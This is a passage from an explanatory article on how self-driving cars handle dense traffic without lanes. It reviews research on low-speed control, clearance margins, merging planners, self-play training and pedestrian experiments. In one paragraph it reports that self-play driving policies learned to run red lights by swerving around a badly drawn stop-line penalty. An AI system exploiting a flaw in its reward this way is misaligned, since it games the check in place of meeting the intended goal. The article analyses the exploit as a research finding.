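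Friction changes as the car starts to move. Dominguez and colleagues found that it was roughly constant from 0.5 to 30 km/h but seemed higher below 0.5 km/h, although they had few readings there. A push just strong enough to start the car is too strong a moment later, and the car lurches unless the software quickly reduces the push. The parts between the motor and the wheels also twist slightly under load and have some slack. Schäfke, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid UKF with Explicit Drivetrain Modeling for Low-Velocity State Estimation*, recorded the motor turning while the car stood still. The effect was small in a gentle start and grew with the force applied.

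Brakes do not release immediately either. The saloon that Pan and colleagues studied has an automatic hold function that keeps the brakes on at a standstill. Some brake pressure remained as the car set off, and the researchers could not determine from the recorded commands when the function switched on. In their simulator, a fixed gentle brake command was too weak to overcome the car's creep at stops, so they added a function that braked harder until the car stood still.

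The computer's speed estimate is also poor at this pace. Ordinary wheel-speed sensors send a limited number of pulses per turn of the wheel. If a sensor sends 48 pulses per turn and the wheel is 2 m around, the car rolls about 4 cm between pulses, which takes 0.3 seconds at 0.5 km/h. In one gentle start that Schäfke and colleagues recorded, the car had reached 1 km/h while one rear sensor still read zero and the other showed about a fifth of the true speed. A controller that relied on those readings could keep adding power to a car that was already moving.

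Electric cars allow a fairly cheap solution to this problem, because the motor has its own, much finer speed sensor. Schäfke and colleagues combined it with the wheel sensors in two ways, one using a physical model of the twisting driveline and the other a neural network. Below 1 km/h, both methods cut the typical speed error by at least 45% compared with simpler methods. Without retuning, they still cut it by at least 41% on a second model of car.

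Older research cars were more limited. In *Low Speed Control of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2012), HosseinNia, Tejado and colleagues used a Citroën C3 whose satellite positioning could resolve 2 cm but gave only five readings a second, so at 2 m/s the car moved 40 cm between readings. When the computer applied the brake, the car took between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds to complete about two-thirds of its eventual change in speed, depending on how hard it braked. HosseinNia and colleagues called driving in congested traffic an unsolved problem, which they attributed to the irregular behaviour of cars at very low speed.

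Passenger comfort limits how sharply the software may correct its mistakes. HosseinNia and colleagues treated 2 m/s² as the limit for comfort, but people also notice jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. A car that could brake at 2 m/s² instantly would stop from 2 m/s in 1 m. If it builds up to that braking over half a second, it needs almost 1.5 m. Easing off the brake over the last half second adds only 2 cm. Most of the extra distance in a smooth stop therefore comes from the start of braking, which is also when a rider cutting in leaves the least room. A car can brake harder in an emergency, but passengers would soon tire of one that did so every few seconds.

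Pan and colleagues provide the best measure of the combined effect of these difficulties. They built a simulated car that reproduced the saloon's lag, creep and brake hold, and had a realistic parking planner drive it. The car completed all 31 manoeuvres for which the planner could find a path. Its median final position error was 3.5 cm and its largest was 10 cm, compared with 0.8 cm and 2.3 cm for an ideal car that obeyed the bicycle model exactly. When they varied the obstacles, starting positions and bay widths, the car finished more than 20 cm off target in 5 of 139 manoeuvres. In the worst of these, it got stuck in a loop of commands and ended 4.6 m away.

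Control to within a few centimetres is thus normal, at least at parking speed, but rare failures can be large. These results come from simulation based on one car, and Pan and colleagues left slopes and slippery surfaces for later work. Dense traffic is also harder than parking because other vehicles can move into the car's path, while parked cars stay still.

### Space beside the car

In the same simulations, the more realistic car passed closer to obstacles on its way into the bay because its controller cut corners slightly to finish in the right place. The average clearance fell from 33 cm to 28 cm. In 10 of the 31 manoeuvres, the clearance fell below 20 cm, the minimum set for the car's ultrasonic sensors.

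Sensors can also miss things near the vehicle's body. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) concerns small vehicles whose laser scanner doesn't cover the area behind them. The software keeps a record of each object for 30 seconds after it was last detected. This is sensible for walls and traffic cones, but a motorbike can enter the blind area after the scanner last covered it, or leave long before the record expires.

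The software must also measure clearance from the vehicle's whole outline. When it checked only the obstacle points nearest the vehicle's centre, it missed a second wall at a corner and reported free space for a vehicle that was already inside the wall.

A rough example shows how much these errors matter. A car 1.9 m wide driving through the middle of a 3.0 m gap between two motorbikes has 55 cm of clearance on each side.

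| Clearance on one side | Centimetres |
|---|---|
| Free space when centred | 55 |
| Car is off its planned line | −10 |
| Car's heading is wrong by 1° over a length of 4.5 m | −8 |
| Software misjudges the other vehicle's outline | −10 |
| Other vehicle drifts sideways | −15 |
| Left over | 12 |

The four errors are assumptions, but measurements make some of them plausible. The 10 cm position error equals the largest error in the 31 simulated parking manoeuvres. A motorbike's outline includes handlebars, knees and often luggage, so 10 cm of error in the outline is hardly pessimistic. Two-wheelers in the Chennai recordings had a typical sideways speed of 0.25 m/s, at which a rider drifts 15 cm in 0.6 seconds.

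Adding the errors in full assumes that they all reduce the margin at once. If they are independent and equally likely to reach the sizes in the table, their combined size is about 22 cm, which leaves 33 cm. But drift grows with time. A rider who moves towards the car at 0.25 m/s for one second covers 25 cm, which shrinks the original 12 cm margin to 2 cm. At twice that speed, the rider uses up the whole margin in less than 0.6 seconds.

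Human drivers usually leave more room than this when traffic is flowing. Wijesekara, Pasindu and Adikariwattage (2026), in *Empirical Calibration Inputs for Micro-Simulation of Heterogeneous, Non-Lane-Based Traffic*, filmed a main road in Sri Lanka from above and measured the smallest sideways gap between each pair of vehicles travelling side by side.

| Average smallest gap (Wijesekara and colleagues) | Below 30 km/h | Above 30 km/h |
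|---|---|---|
| Car and car | 1.34 m | 1.49 m |
| Car and three-wheeler | 1.20 m | 1.20 m |
| Car and motorcycle | 1.01 m | 1.17 m |
| Motorcycle and motorcycle | 0.93 m | 1.03 m |

A car 1.9 m wide would need a gap of 3.9 m to keep 1.01 m on both sides. The 3.0 m gap in the budget is therefore tighter than these drivers usually accepted. At their average distance from motorcycles, a self-driving car with the same errors would have 58 cm to spare. Drivers leave more room on average when overtaking cyclists. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) found an average distance of 1.69 m and a minimum of 0.88 m.

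The Sri Lankan figures come from free-flowing traffic, so they probably overstate the gaps in a jam. Wijesekara and colleagues list congested roads for future research. Their car figures are also a little odd, because they counted only pairs whose reference points were within 2.5 m of each other. If those points were at the vehicles' centres, two ordinary cars would have had at most about 0.7 m between them. The comparison between vehicle types is probably more reliable than the exact distances.

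RSS is a stricter test. The earlier example required 50 cm plus a small allowance, so a gap of 55 cm barely passes, and it fails once the software accounts for its own measurement errors.

### A controller for traffic without lanes

In April 2026, two engineers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, with funding from Honda's Indian subsidiary, published a controller for dense traffic without lanes. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (Khound and Chakraborty, 2026) replaces the painted lane with a line that the software recalculates from the positions of nearby vehicles.

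The software first sorts nearby vehicles into zones. The front zone is a wedge that extends 10° to either side of straight ahead and reaches 7 m. The left and right zones reach 12 m. A vehicle belongs to every zone its outline touches.

The wedge-shaped front zone is narrow close to the car and becomes as wide as a typical car only about 5.2 m from its tip. A motorbike that has just cut in at the front corner can therefore be directly in the car's path but outside the zone. The software then ignores the motorbike when it sets the target speed, although a later collision check may still detect it.

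The target speed is roughly the lowest of three values. The first is a normal cruising speed. The second is the speed from which the car could stop behind the vehicles in front:

v = √(2b(D − s))

Here b is the car's maximum braking of 3 m/s², D is the average distance to the vehicles in the front zone, weighted towards the nearer ones, and s is the distance to keep at a standstill. The third value limits sideways acceleration in a turn to 1 m/s². For a wheelbase of 2.5 m, it is 5.3 m/s with the front wheels at 5° and 3.1 m/s at 15°, the controller's maximum steering angle.

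Suppose a motorbike is 4.5 m ahead of the self-driving car and another car is 6.5 m ahead, measured between the centres of the vehicles. Khound and Chakraborty give no value for s, so this example uses 4 m, which would leave about 0.8 m between the self-driving car's bumper and the motorbike. The weighted average distance is 5.3 m, so the speed limit for braking is √(2 × 3 × 1.3), or about 2.8 m/s. This is lower than the limit for a 5° turn, so it becomes the self-driving car's target speed.

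If the software had used only the distance to the motorbike, the speed would have been 1.7 m/s. The more distant car raises the average, which lets the ego vehicle go faster without making the motorbike any safer. From 2.8 m/s the ego vehicle needs 1.3 m to stop, which is the entire gap to the motorbike, so any delay would cause a collision if the motorbike stopped dead.

In other situations the rule is very cautious, because it treats the vehicle in front as stationary. Even if s were zero, a gap of 7 m would limit the car to 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. In a stream moving at 30 km/h, the car would drop back whenever someone entered the front zone and speed up again once they left.

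Next, the software works out the virtual lane. It averages the sideways positions of the vehicles on the left and the left edge of the road, again giving more weight to whatever is nearer, then subtracts an allowance for vehicle width and clearance. It does the same on the right and aims for the midpoint between the two results. Like the average distance ahead, this can mislead, because several distant vehicles can shift the midpoint towards a rider right beside the car.

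A feedback controller then steers towards the virtual lane and adjusts the speed. The steering command depends on how far the car will be from the line some distance ahead, on the error in its heading, and on how quickly both errors are changing. The acceleration command depends in the same way on the error in speed. Khound and Chakraborty show that small errors die out if the controller's settings are positive and the line is straight. Their proof assumes that the car takes up each new steering angle and acceleration at once, without the creep, slack or delay measured above. The steering correction also weakens as the car slows, because steering works only while the car is moving forward.

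Feedback alone can be too aggressive when the surroundings change suddenly, so a second layer looks ahead. It tries many combinations of steering and acceleration and uses the bicycle model to simulate where each would take the car over the next second. It assumes that every neighbour keeps its present speed and direction. Each simulated path then receives a cost made up of five parts:

| Part of the cost | What raises it |
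|---|---|
| Road edge | Getting close to either edge |
| Collision | Any overlap with a neighbour's predicted outline, which makes the cost infinite |
| Clearance | Getting close to a neighbour, in proportion to 1 divided by the distance squared |
| Feedback | Departing from the feedback controller's commands |
| Smoothness | Changing the steering or acceleration abruptly |

The car follows the path with the lowest total penalty and repeats the process every 0.1 seconds. The clearance rule penalises passing a rider at 20 cm about 25 times as heavily as passing at 1 m, but doesn't forbid it. The car can therefore squeeze through a gap that a fixed minimum clearance would rule out, if the alternatives are worse.

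Checking the path one second ahead is enough at 2 m/s, because the car can stop in 0.7 seconds. From 30 km/h it needs 2.8 seconds and 11.6 m, so the path can look clear for the next second even though the car is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

If every path leads to a predicted collision, the software falls back on the feedback controller's commands. This is a weak choice because those commands haven't been checked for collisions, and the second layer exists because they can be unsafe. The software in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* instead carries out a path only if the first half second is clear and the vehicle could then brake without touching anything. If no path passes, the vehicle stops, and after half a second it may reverse along the path it has just driven. In a jam, riders would already have filled the space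 behind it, so the car couldn't reverse, and stopping whenever no path is clearly safe brings back the freezing robot problem. At walking pace, though, a car that stops will usually do less harm than one that continues into a predicted collision.

The evidence for the controller is thin. Khound and Chakraborty simulated a one-way road 10 m wide with ten other vehicles at about 30 km/h. They report that the car avoided collisions in a range of scenarios, but they show only one 10-second run and give no success rate or comparison with another controller. The other vehicles kept nearly constant speeds, as the software assumes they will, so the simulation barely tested what happens when the software's predictions are wrong.

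The traffic was also fairly sparse. Even if all ten vehicles were within 12 m of the car, ahead or behind, there would be one vehicle per 24 m² of road. The densest patch in the Chennai recordings had one per 3 m², with traffic moving at about a quarter of the speed or less. The controller is a clear example of how to drive without lanes, but the simulation gives little evidence of whether it would work in a jam. Its designers plan to test it next in a more realistic simulator and on two-way roads.

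### Whether control or prediction is the tighter limit

In the clearance budget, the car's own position and heading account for 18 cm of error, and the other vehicle's outline and drift account for 25 cm. The car can continually measure and correct its own errors, so they stay within a few centimetres most of the time, but uncertainty about a rider keeps growing until the software gets a new observation and the car has had time to respond.

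A car can also control its position very well and still respond poorly to others. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), another vehicle moved towards the lane of an automated car travelling at about 30 km/h. The automated car braked, in some runs to as little as 1.2 m/s, but it drifted no more than 3.4 cm sideways and did not measurably steer away in any of 153 runs. As the vehicles passed, their centres were between 1.81 and 2.16 m apart, about the width of one vehicle, so there was almost no space between their sides. More accurate steering would not have helped, because the car did not steer to make room.

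In moving traffic, prediction is therefore probably a tighter limit than control. Control matters more in the first few centimetres after a standstill, where speed readings are worst and the car may lurch. Better sensors and a good driveline model can remove much of that error, however.

Low speed makes prediction easier as well. A car at 2 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² stops in about one second, during which a rider drifting at 0.25 m/s moves 25 cm. At 30 km/h the same car needs just over three seconds, and the rider could drift 77 cm. To avoid hitting anyone at a crawl, the software must predict well what people will do in the next second, but crossing a junction requires predictions several seconds ahead. What riders do in that time depends partly on what the car does first.

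## Experiments with simulated drivers and with real people

When a self-driving car edges into a junction, what nearby riders do next depends partly on how the car moves. Researchers can study this only by letting the car and the riders respond to each other, in a simulator or with real people. Most have used simulators, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the results depend heavily on how the simulated drivers behave.

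### The simulated driver

Many of these simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, give it in this form, with slightly different symbols:

acceleration = a [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

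s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − u) / (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Driver's speed | 3 m/s |
| v₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 5 m/s |
| u | Speed of the vehicle ahead | 3 m/s |
| s | Actual gap to that vehicle | 4 m |
| s* | Gap the driver wants | to be found |
| s₀ | Gap the driver keeps at a standstill | 1 m |
| T | Time gap the driver likes to keep | 1 s |
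| a | Greatest acceleration | 2 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |

In the example, the driver wants a gap of 4 m and has one, so the formula gives a slight deceleration of 0.3 m/s². With no vehicle ahead, the driver would accelerate at 1.7 m/s². If another car pulls in at the same speed and leaves only 2 m, the driver brakes at 6.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

The IDM responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. A car edging in from the side has no effect until some other rule makes it the new vehicle ahead, and from then on the simulated driver always gives it room. The IDM therefore can't predict whether a driver will let someone in, so each research group had to write its own rule for that.

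### Merging into small gaps, 2019 to 2021

Researchers employed or funded by the Honda Research Institute produced three early studies of merging in dense traffic. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, simulated a 4.8 m car that had to enter a lane where the average gap was 2.4, 4.8 or 9.6 m. The software searched a game tree, a branching diagram of possible moves and replies. Ten other drivers with two options each would produce 1,024 combinations to check at every step, so Isele split the problem in two.

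The software first ranked the gaps by length, distance and the apparent willingness of the driver behind each one to yield. It gave every driver the same initial willingness score, then revised it based on what the driver did. It then considered only the driver behind the chosen gap, testing four possible moves by the car against two possible replies, braking and carrying on. It rejected any move from which the car couldn't retreat if the driver carried on.

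In the densest traffic, the average merging time fell from 15.2 to 14.4 seconds when the planner looked ahead to a second gap in case the first attempt failed. In the lightest traffic, merging took 4.5 seconds either way. Isele gave no success or collision rates and compared the planner only with simpler versions of itself, so the study describes the method more thoroughly than it tests it.

Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead used trial and error to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Their policy was "model-free", meaning that it did not explicitly predict how other drivers would react.

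Saxena and colleagues gave their car 40 seconds to change lanes before a dead end, in traffic moving at 2 to 5 m/s. The 60 other vehicles were each 4 m long, with gaps of 0.5 to 3 m between them. The researchers compared the policy with two planners. One assumed that every other vehicle would keep its speed and direction, and braked hard if its path looked blocked. The other used a neural network to predict how nearby vehicles would move. In the harder version of the test, half the vehicles stopped and started at intervals.

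| Successful lane changes in stop-and-go traffic (Saxena and colleagues) | Cooperative drivers | Mixed drivers | Aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner assuming constant speeds (better of two settings) | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Planner with neural-network predictions | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Learned policy | 85.5% | 87% | 80% |

The first planner drove into other vehicles when it checked only the start of its path for collisions, and it froze when it checked too far ahead. Saxena and colleagues left a standard rule-based model of lane changing out of the results because it rarely began to move over.

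The table understates the learned policy's performance, because the policy had to stay in the new lane for five seconds to succeed, while the planner with predictions only had to enter it. The policy was also faster, taking 16 to 18 seconds compared with the planner's 24 to 29. But Saxena and colleagues counted collisions as failures along with running out of road or time, so the success rates don't show how often the policy collided. Even in successful runs, its closest distance to another vehicle averaged 30 to 38 cm, and the errors in the earlier clearance budget would use up most or all of that.

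Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) counted collisions separately in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. Their car joined a main road from a slip road, and each driver on the main road had a hidden cooperation level between 0 and 1. One policy received only positions and speeds. A second also received a running estimate of each driver's cooperation level, and a third received the true level.

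When training began in dense traffic, the policy learned to stay on the slip road, where the car avoided all collisions but never merged. Learning by trial and error had produced the freezing robot problem without the growing circles of uncertainty described earlier. Bouton and colleagues avoided this problem by starting training in lighter traffic.

Bouton and colleagues then tested each policy in 1,000 simulated merges. The policy given only positions and speeds collided in 2% of them, and the other two did in about 0.6%. At 0.6%, a car that merged ten times a day would have a collision roughly every 17 days. They say their policies would need a separate safety mechanism before being used on a road.

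They also tested planners that simulated many possible futures before each move. A planner given every driver's true cooperation level never collided, but it often ran out of time. One programmed to assume that every driver would cooperate was the fastest, and one programmed to assume that none would was the slowest and ran out of time most often. All the planners without this information collided in well over 1% of merges. These results support Trautman's warning about planners that misjudge cooperation, at least for simulated drivers.

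The traffic was less dense than the title suggests. The main road was 150 m long and held 10 to 14 cars, each 4 m long. Even with 14 cars, the average gap was 6.7 m, longer than the merging car. Some gaps were under 2 m, but in many runs the merging car may have found enough room without another car yielding.

Only one of the four groups tested its planner on a real road. In *EPSILON*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a planner that simulates how nearby drivers would respond to each manoeuvre it could make. They first tested it in simulation, with a broken-down car blocking the lane. When the other drivers were least willing to yield, a version that ignored its own effect on them stayed stuck behind the broken-down car. Another version, which assumed that the driver behind would make room, merged but in one example nearly hit the car behind. The researchers measured danger by how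 far a version's plans broke the RSS rules, and scored this one almost nine times as dangerous as the full system. The full system merged just as quickly, but moved over only while it could still back out.

In the road tests, the car made four drives along a 12.5 km stretch of busy urban expressway, without lidar or a detailed map. It completed 40 of 49 lane changes. A human took over seven times, or about once every 7 km. Three of the takeovers came when poor sensor readings led the car to begin a lane change at a bad moment, and two came when aggressive drivers blocked it.

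Three of the drives averaged 56 to 61 km/h. The other ran into traffic jams and averaged 31 km/h, and on that drive the car completed five of eight lane changes and needed three takeovers. Eight attempts are too few to measure the effect of congestion, but Ding and colleagues plausibly attribute the worse result to more aggressive drivers near the jammed exits and to closely packed vehicles hiding one another from the cameras. They also note that they could have reduced takeovers by making the car more cautious. A low takeover rate is therefore weak evidence of skill in dense traffic unless the car also makes progress.

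### Yielding written into the simulator

In all four simulations, the car succeeded partly by finding out what made the other drivers yield. The designers had chosen what that was.

| Study | What made a simulated driver yield | What the car could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Isele | The car had moved sideways past a randomly chosen point; before that, the driver might speed up to block it | Edge further over |
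| Saxena and colleagues | A random draw every 0.2 s while the car was in the driver's view | Keep its nose in view and wait |
| Bouton and colleagues | The car would reach the merge point first, by a margin that depended on the driver | Speed up |
| Ding and colleagues | The car's centre was within a set distance of the middle of the driver's lane, from 1.75 to 2.55 m | Edge further over |

The random draws in the study by Saxena and colleagues made persistence unrealistically effective. An unwilling driver who slows down on only 10% of draws has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of slowing at least once in five seconds, because there are 25 draws in that time. On a real road, a driver who has decided not to let the car in may stick to that decision for the whole five seconds. If one driver in ten is willing to yield and the rest never change their minds, the car's chance with any given driver stays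 at 10% however long it waits. The trained policy repeatedly probed the neighbouring lane, a tactic well suited to the simulator's repeated draws.

Under the rule that Bouton and colleagues used, simulated drivers are more likely to yield if the car speeds up. Suppose a driver will reach the merge point in two seconds. Half of all drivers yield if the car will get there in one second, and three-quarters yield if it speeds up and will get there in half a second. But real drivers may speed up too. In one road test by Ding and colleagues, a driver raced their car to keep it out of the lane. They describe this behavior as common in the area.

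The policy with the running estimate also had the advantage of judging how cooperative a simulated driver was by comparing the driver's movements with the very formula that controlled them. No such formula exists for real drivers, so the policy's 0.6% collision rate could easily be higher on a road.

Researchers knew about this weakness at the time. Isele argued that driving learned in simulation rarely transfers to real vehicles, and that software trained against other agents tends to specialise in beating those agents. One remedy is to train against more varied drivers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020), Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues first trained a merging policy against simulated drivers that followed written rules. They then trained lane-keeping drivers against a mixture of rule-followers and that merging policy. Finally, they trained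 a new merging policy against the enlarged population and repeated the cycle.

All the merging policies succeeded in more than 90% of tests, with gaps of 1 to 6 m between vehicles. The later policies did better with driver types that were not in their training. But all of them collided more than 2% of the time, and the unfamiliar drivers came from the same simulator as the training drivers.

Liu and colleagues tested their planner on recorded traffic from a Californian motorway instead. The planner estimated whether each driver meant to yield or carry on, and it completed 193 of 198 merges, with one collision. The test was non-reactive, because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner did. Each recording also contained a real driver who had merged at that spot. The gap that others made for that driver may still have been there, so the planner could have succeeded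 by finding it, without getting another driver to yield.

### Newer methods and self-play

Later researchers have tried to make such policies smoother and less overconfident. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines an area around each road user where that person has right of way, and penalises the car for entering it. In the CARLA driving simulator, this method increased the shortest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%, and reduced acceleration by 23.5%. In a jam full of motorbikes, however, a longer gap gives riders more room to cut in.

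Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, deal with wrong predictions. Their software assigns a probability to each of five things a nearby driver might do, such as slow down or change lanes. The less certain the prediction, the wider the range of behaviour the software takes into account, and training scores each of the car's moves by the worst case in that range. They report better safety and comfort with no loss of efficiency on simulated roads with two to four lanes. The other drivers were still scripted, in aggressive, normal and cautious styles.

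This caution may go too far in traffic that is hard to predict. The software measures uncertainty by entropy, a number that grows as the probabilities become more even. Under its formula, the range covers every possible behaviour once the entropy reaches 1. If three of the five actions look equally likely for every neighbour, the entropy is 1.1. The car would then learn to prepare for the worst from every neighbour, and planners that do this in a crowd tend to stop moving.

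Self-play replaces the simulator's scripted drivers with copies of the policy being trained, so every road user is still learning. The best-known example is Gigaflow. According to *Pictura* (2026), it used no real-world data, yet it matched or beat the best earlier systems on three major driving benchmarks and could drive on maps it had never seen. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road.

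Copies of one policy might all drive alike, so designers vary the rewards each copy receives. Sisask and colleagues set each copy's collision penalty at random between zero and a maximum. As a result, some simulated drivers put avoiding contact above everything else, while others did little to avoid it. This exposes the policy to a wider range of driving behavior during training than a single rule for yielding would.

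Sisask and colleagues trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, to prepare a real car for the city's streets. In CARLA, their policies became blocked in 17% of test scenarios. Some of these were standoffs in which the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another came towards it, both braked in time, and then neither cleared the way. The other car ran on CARLA's own software, so the habits the policy had learned among copies of itself didn't help. Their policies scored 30 or less out of 100 on one set of routes where Gigaflow scored 93. Gigaflow was never blocked in any of the three benchmarks they compared, so standoffs are not inevitable with self-play. Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's.

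Their policies also learned to run red lights without being penalised. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove past it. Self-play can remove a badly written yielding rule, but the policies it trains can still exploit other mistakes in the simulator.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to pedestrians and cyclists, who learn alongside the cars and have their own rewards and ways of moving. On a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles Waymo's recordings of real roads, SHRED scored 0.631, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow, whose pedestrians followed a script in that test. SHRED's score fell to 0.604 when all road users shared the same rewards and ways of moving. SHRED was clearly better at reproducing how soon vehicles would collide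 if they kept going, but Gigaflow was better at reproducing the distances between objects, which matter a good deal in a jam. As a planner, SHRED outscored every rival tested on 80 scenarios that required a lot of interaction.

Two other systems from 2026, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* and *Pictura*, train the policy on simple images rendered from the car's viewpoint, whereas earlier self-play systems used a list of objects and their positions. Training on images is closer to driving with cameras, though these images leave out most of the detail of a real street.

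In self-play, copies of a driving policy that practise together can settle on any convention for who yields, such as letting the longer vehicle go first. The convention will work among the copies, but people may follow a different one. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. That model has to be built from recordings, so a policy for Hanoi would probably need recordings from Hanoi.

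The training traffic was also much sparser than a traffic jam. Sisask and colleagues started 32 moving vehicles at least 15 m apart in a square 200 m across. In the densest patch of the Chennai recordings, a circle of 15 m radius would hold more than 200 vehicles. SHRED starts its cyclists in the middle of a lane and rewards them for staying near the kerb. Nothing in the method rules out training on swarms of motorbikes, and it may be the most promising way to do so, but these experiments have not shown that it works.

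### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Real people are a harder test than simulated drivers because nobody has programmed them to yield. In 2013, Trautman and colleagues reported 488 runs in which a small robot crossed a busy university cafeteria. They compared several planners and also had people steer the robot by remote control.

A planner that only reacted to whatever was nearby failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. The best planner predicted everyone's paths jointly, as described earlier, and allowed for several possible destinations per person. At close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as the human operators. Another planner, more advanced than the reactive one, predicted each person's path separately and did not allow for cooperation. It behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner, and more than twice as often as a simpler joint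 planner.

This is good evidence that real people make room for a robot, and that a planner works better when it accounts for this. But it doesn't establish a density at which a self-driving car would freeze. One or two people could let the small robot through by shifting half a step, whereas a whole group would have to move for a car. The planners are also more than a decade old.

### Pedestrians against a very slow vehicle

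In April 2026, Soni and Fox reported the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real automated vehicle and real pedestrians. They asked 27 volunteers to each walk across the path of a small one-person vehicle 20 times. Neither the vehicle nor the pedestrian could swerve, so one had to let the other go first.

For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s. At a normal pace the volunteers would have crossed long before it arrived, so they had to take small steps and put one foot on each floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower. When the vehicle and a volunteer were on course to meet, the vehicle's software chose every half second between full speed and half speed, with probabilities taken from the model. The software counted a collision as a loss of 100 seconds.

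The vehicle could not stop for pedestrians by itself. Soni and Fox removed people from the images it used to avoid obstacles, because it would otherwise have tried to drive around them. A person on board held down a switch and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a real conflict over who would go first. Hardly anyone had yielded 4 m from the meeting point, but unless the vehicle yielded first, nearly everyone had by the time they reached it. Sequential Chicken reproduced this pattern well when Soni and Fox set the penalty for a collision at just 3 seconds. They also tried 2 seconds and values from 10 to a million seconds.

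In the simple one-move game, someone who would lose 2 seconds by yielding goes two times out of three if a crash counts as a loss of 3 seconds, compared with twice in a million in the earlier example. The volunteers obviously considered a road accident worse than a 3-second wait, but they knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone could stop it, and the model counts merely getting too close as a collision. Earlier virtual-reality experiments, in which simulated cars could hit people, also produced surprisingly low values for the loss from a crash. Something besides fear of the vehicle's weight must therefore also make people yield in such tests, and discomfort at its approach is a reasonable explanation.

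The model fitted less well close to the vehicle. It predicts that a person within a metre of the meeting point will yield about half the time at each step, but nearly all of the volunteers who got that close yielded. Few people got that close, so this had little effect on the overall fit.

Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this figure is a poor measure of how assertive they were. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the meeting point after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each loss, which would have pulled almost any group towards an even split.

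### Whether people take advantage of automation

The person on board had to make three emergency stops. Each time, the pedestrian admitted to deliberately testing whether the vehicle would stop, and said they would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop as a safeguard. This is direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they trust a vehicle to stop, though it comes from at most three of the 27 volunteers.

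Soni and Fox had no human driver for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether people treat an automated vehicle differently from a human-driven one. They had also told the volunteers that the vehicle would sometimes try to go first, "like a human driver". The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim that people quickly learn to push in front of a vehicle that always stops. Soni and Fox support that claim with an earlier video analysis of automated vehicles in traffic. Without a comparison, such footage can't show that the people who stepped out would have waited for a human driver.

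A fair test would use the same car, driven the same way, and vary only what people believe about who is driving. It would also have to be large. Suppose half of all pedestrians push in front of a human driver and 60% push in front of an automated car. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 independent encounters of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A study with two dozen volunteers could easily miss an effect of this size.

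Even a small effect could matter in informal traffic, where most people already push in. If half of people push in, a waiting car lets an average of one through before somebody yields, and at 60% the average is 1.5. But if the share rises from 90% to 95%, the average more than doubles, from 9 people to 19. Researchers in a city where most drivers give way could reasonably call a difference of five percentage points harmless, but the same difference in Ho Chi Minh City might leave a car stuck at a junction for twice as long.

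### From slow machines to a two-tonne car

A two-tonne car moving at 2 m/s has 4,000 joules of kinetic energy, a hundred times as much as at the test vehicle's 0.2 m/s. People on foot therefore have a much better reason to yield to a car in a jam than the volunteers had. Road users also have less time to decide. A volunteer 4 m from the meeting point needed about ten seconds to reach it, while someone walking normally needs three, and a motorbike at the Chennai average of 2.5 m/s needs less than two.

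But people are also more willing to push in if they expect the car to stop. The test vehicle stopped only when the person on board stopped it, whereas a robotaxi has to brake for people. As in the game of Chicken, the more people trust the brakes, the less the threat of injury deters them. People might therefore push in front of a heavy car with reliable brakes more readily than a slow vehicle that doesn't stop by itself.

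The finding that probably transfers best to cars is that people respond to a machine's movement well before it touches them. The cafeteria crowd and the volunteers both did, though neither had much to fear from the machine. A car can use this response by creeping forward early and visibly while other people still have room to stop, as RSS permits. How much room the car would gain is uncertain, because motorcyclists can ride around the front of it, while Soni and Fox required their volunteers to walk in a straight line.

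Volunteers also interact with an automated car for only an hour or so, which is too short to form a habit. Residents who pass the same robotaxis every day have months to learn what they can get away with around the cars. Researchers can find out how residents use that knowledge only by observing a working fleet.

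## Recorded traffic: how well trained models predict and plan

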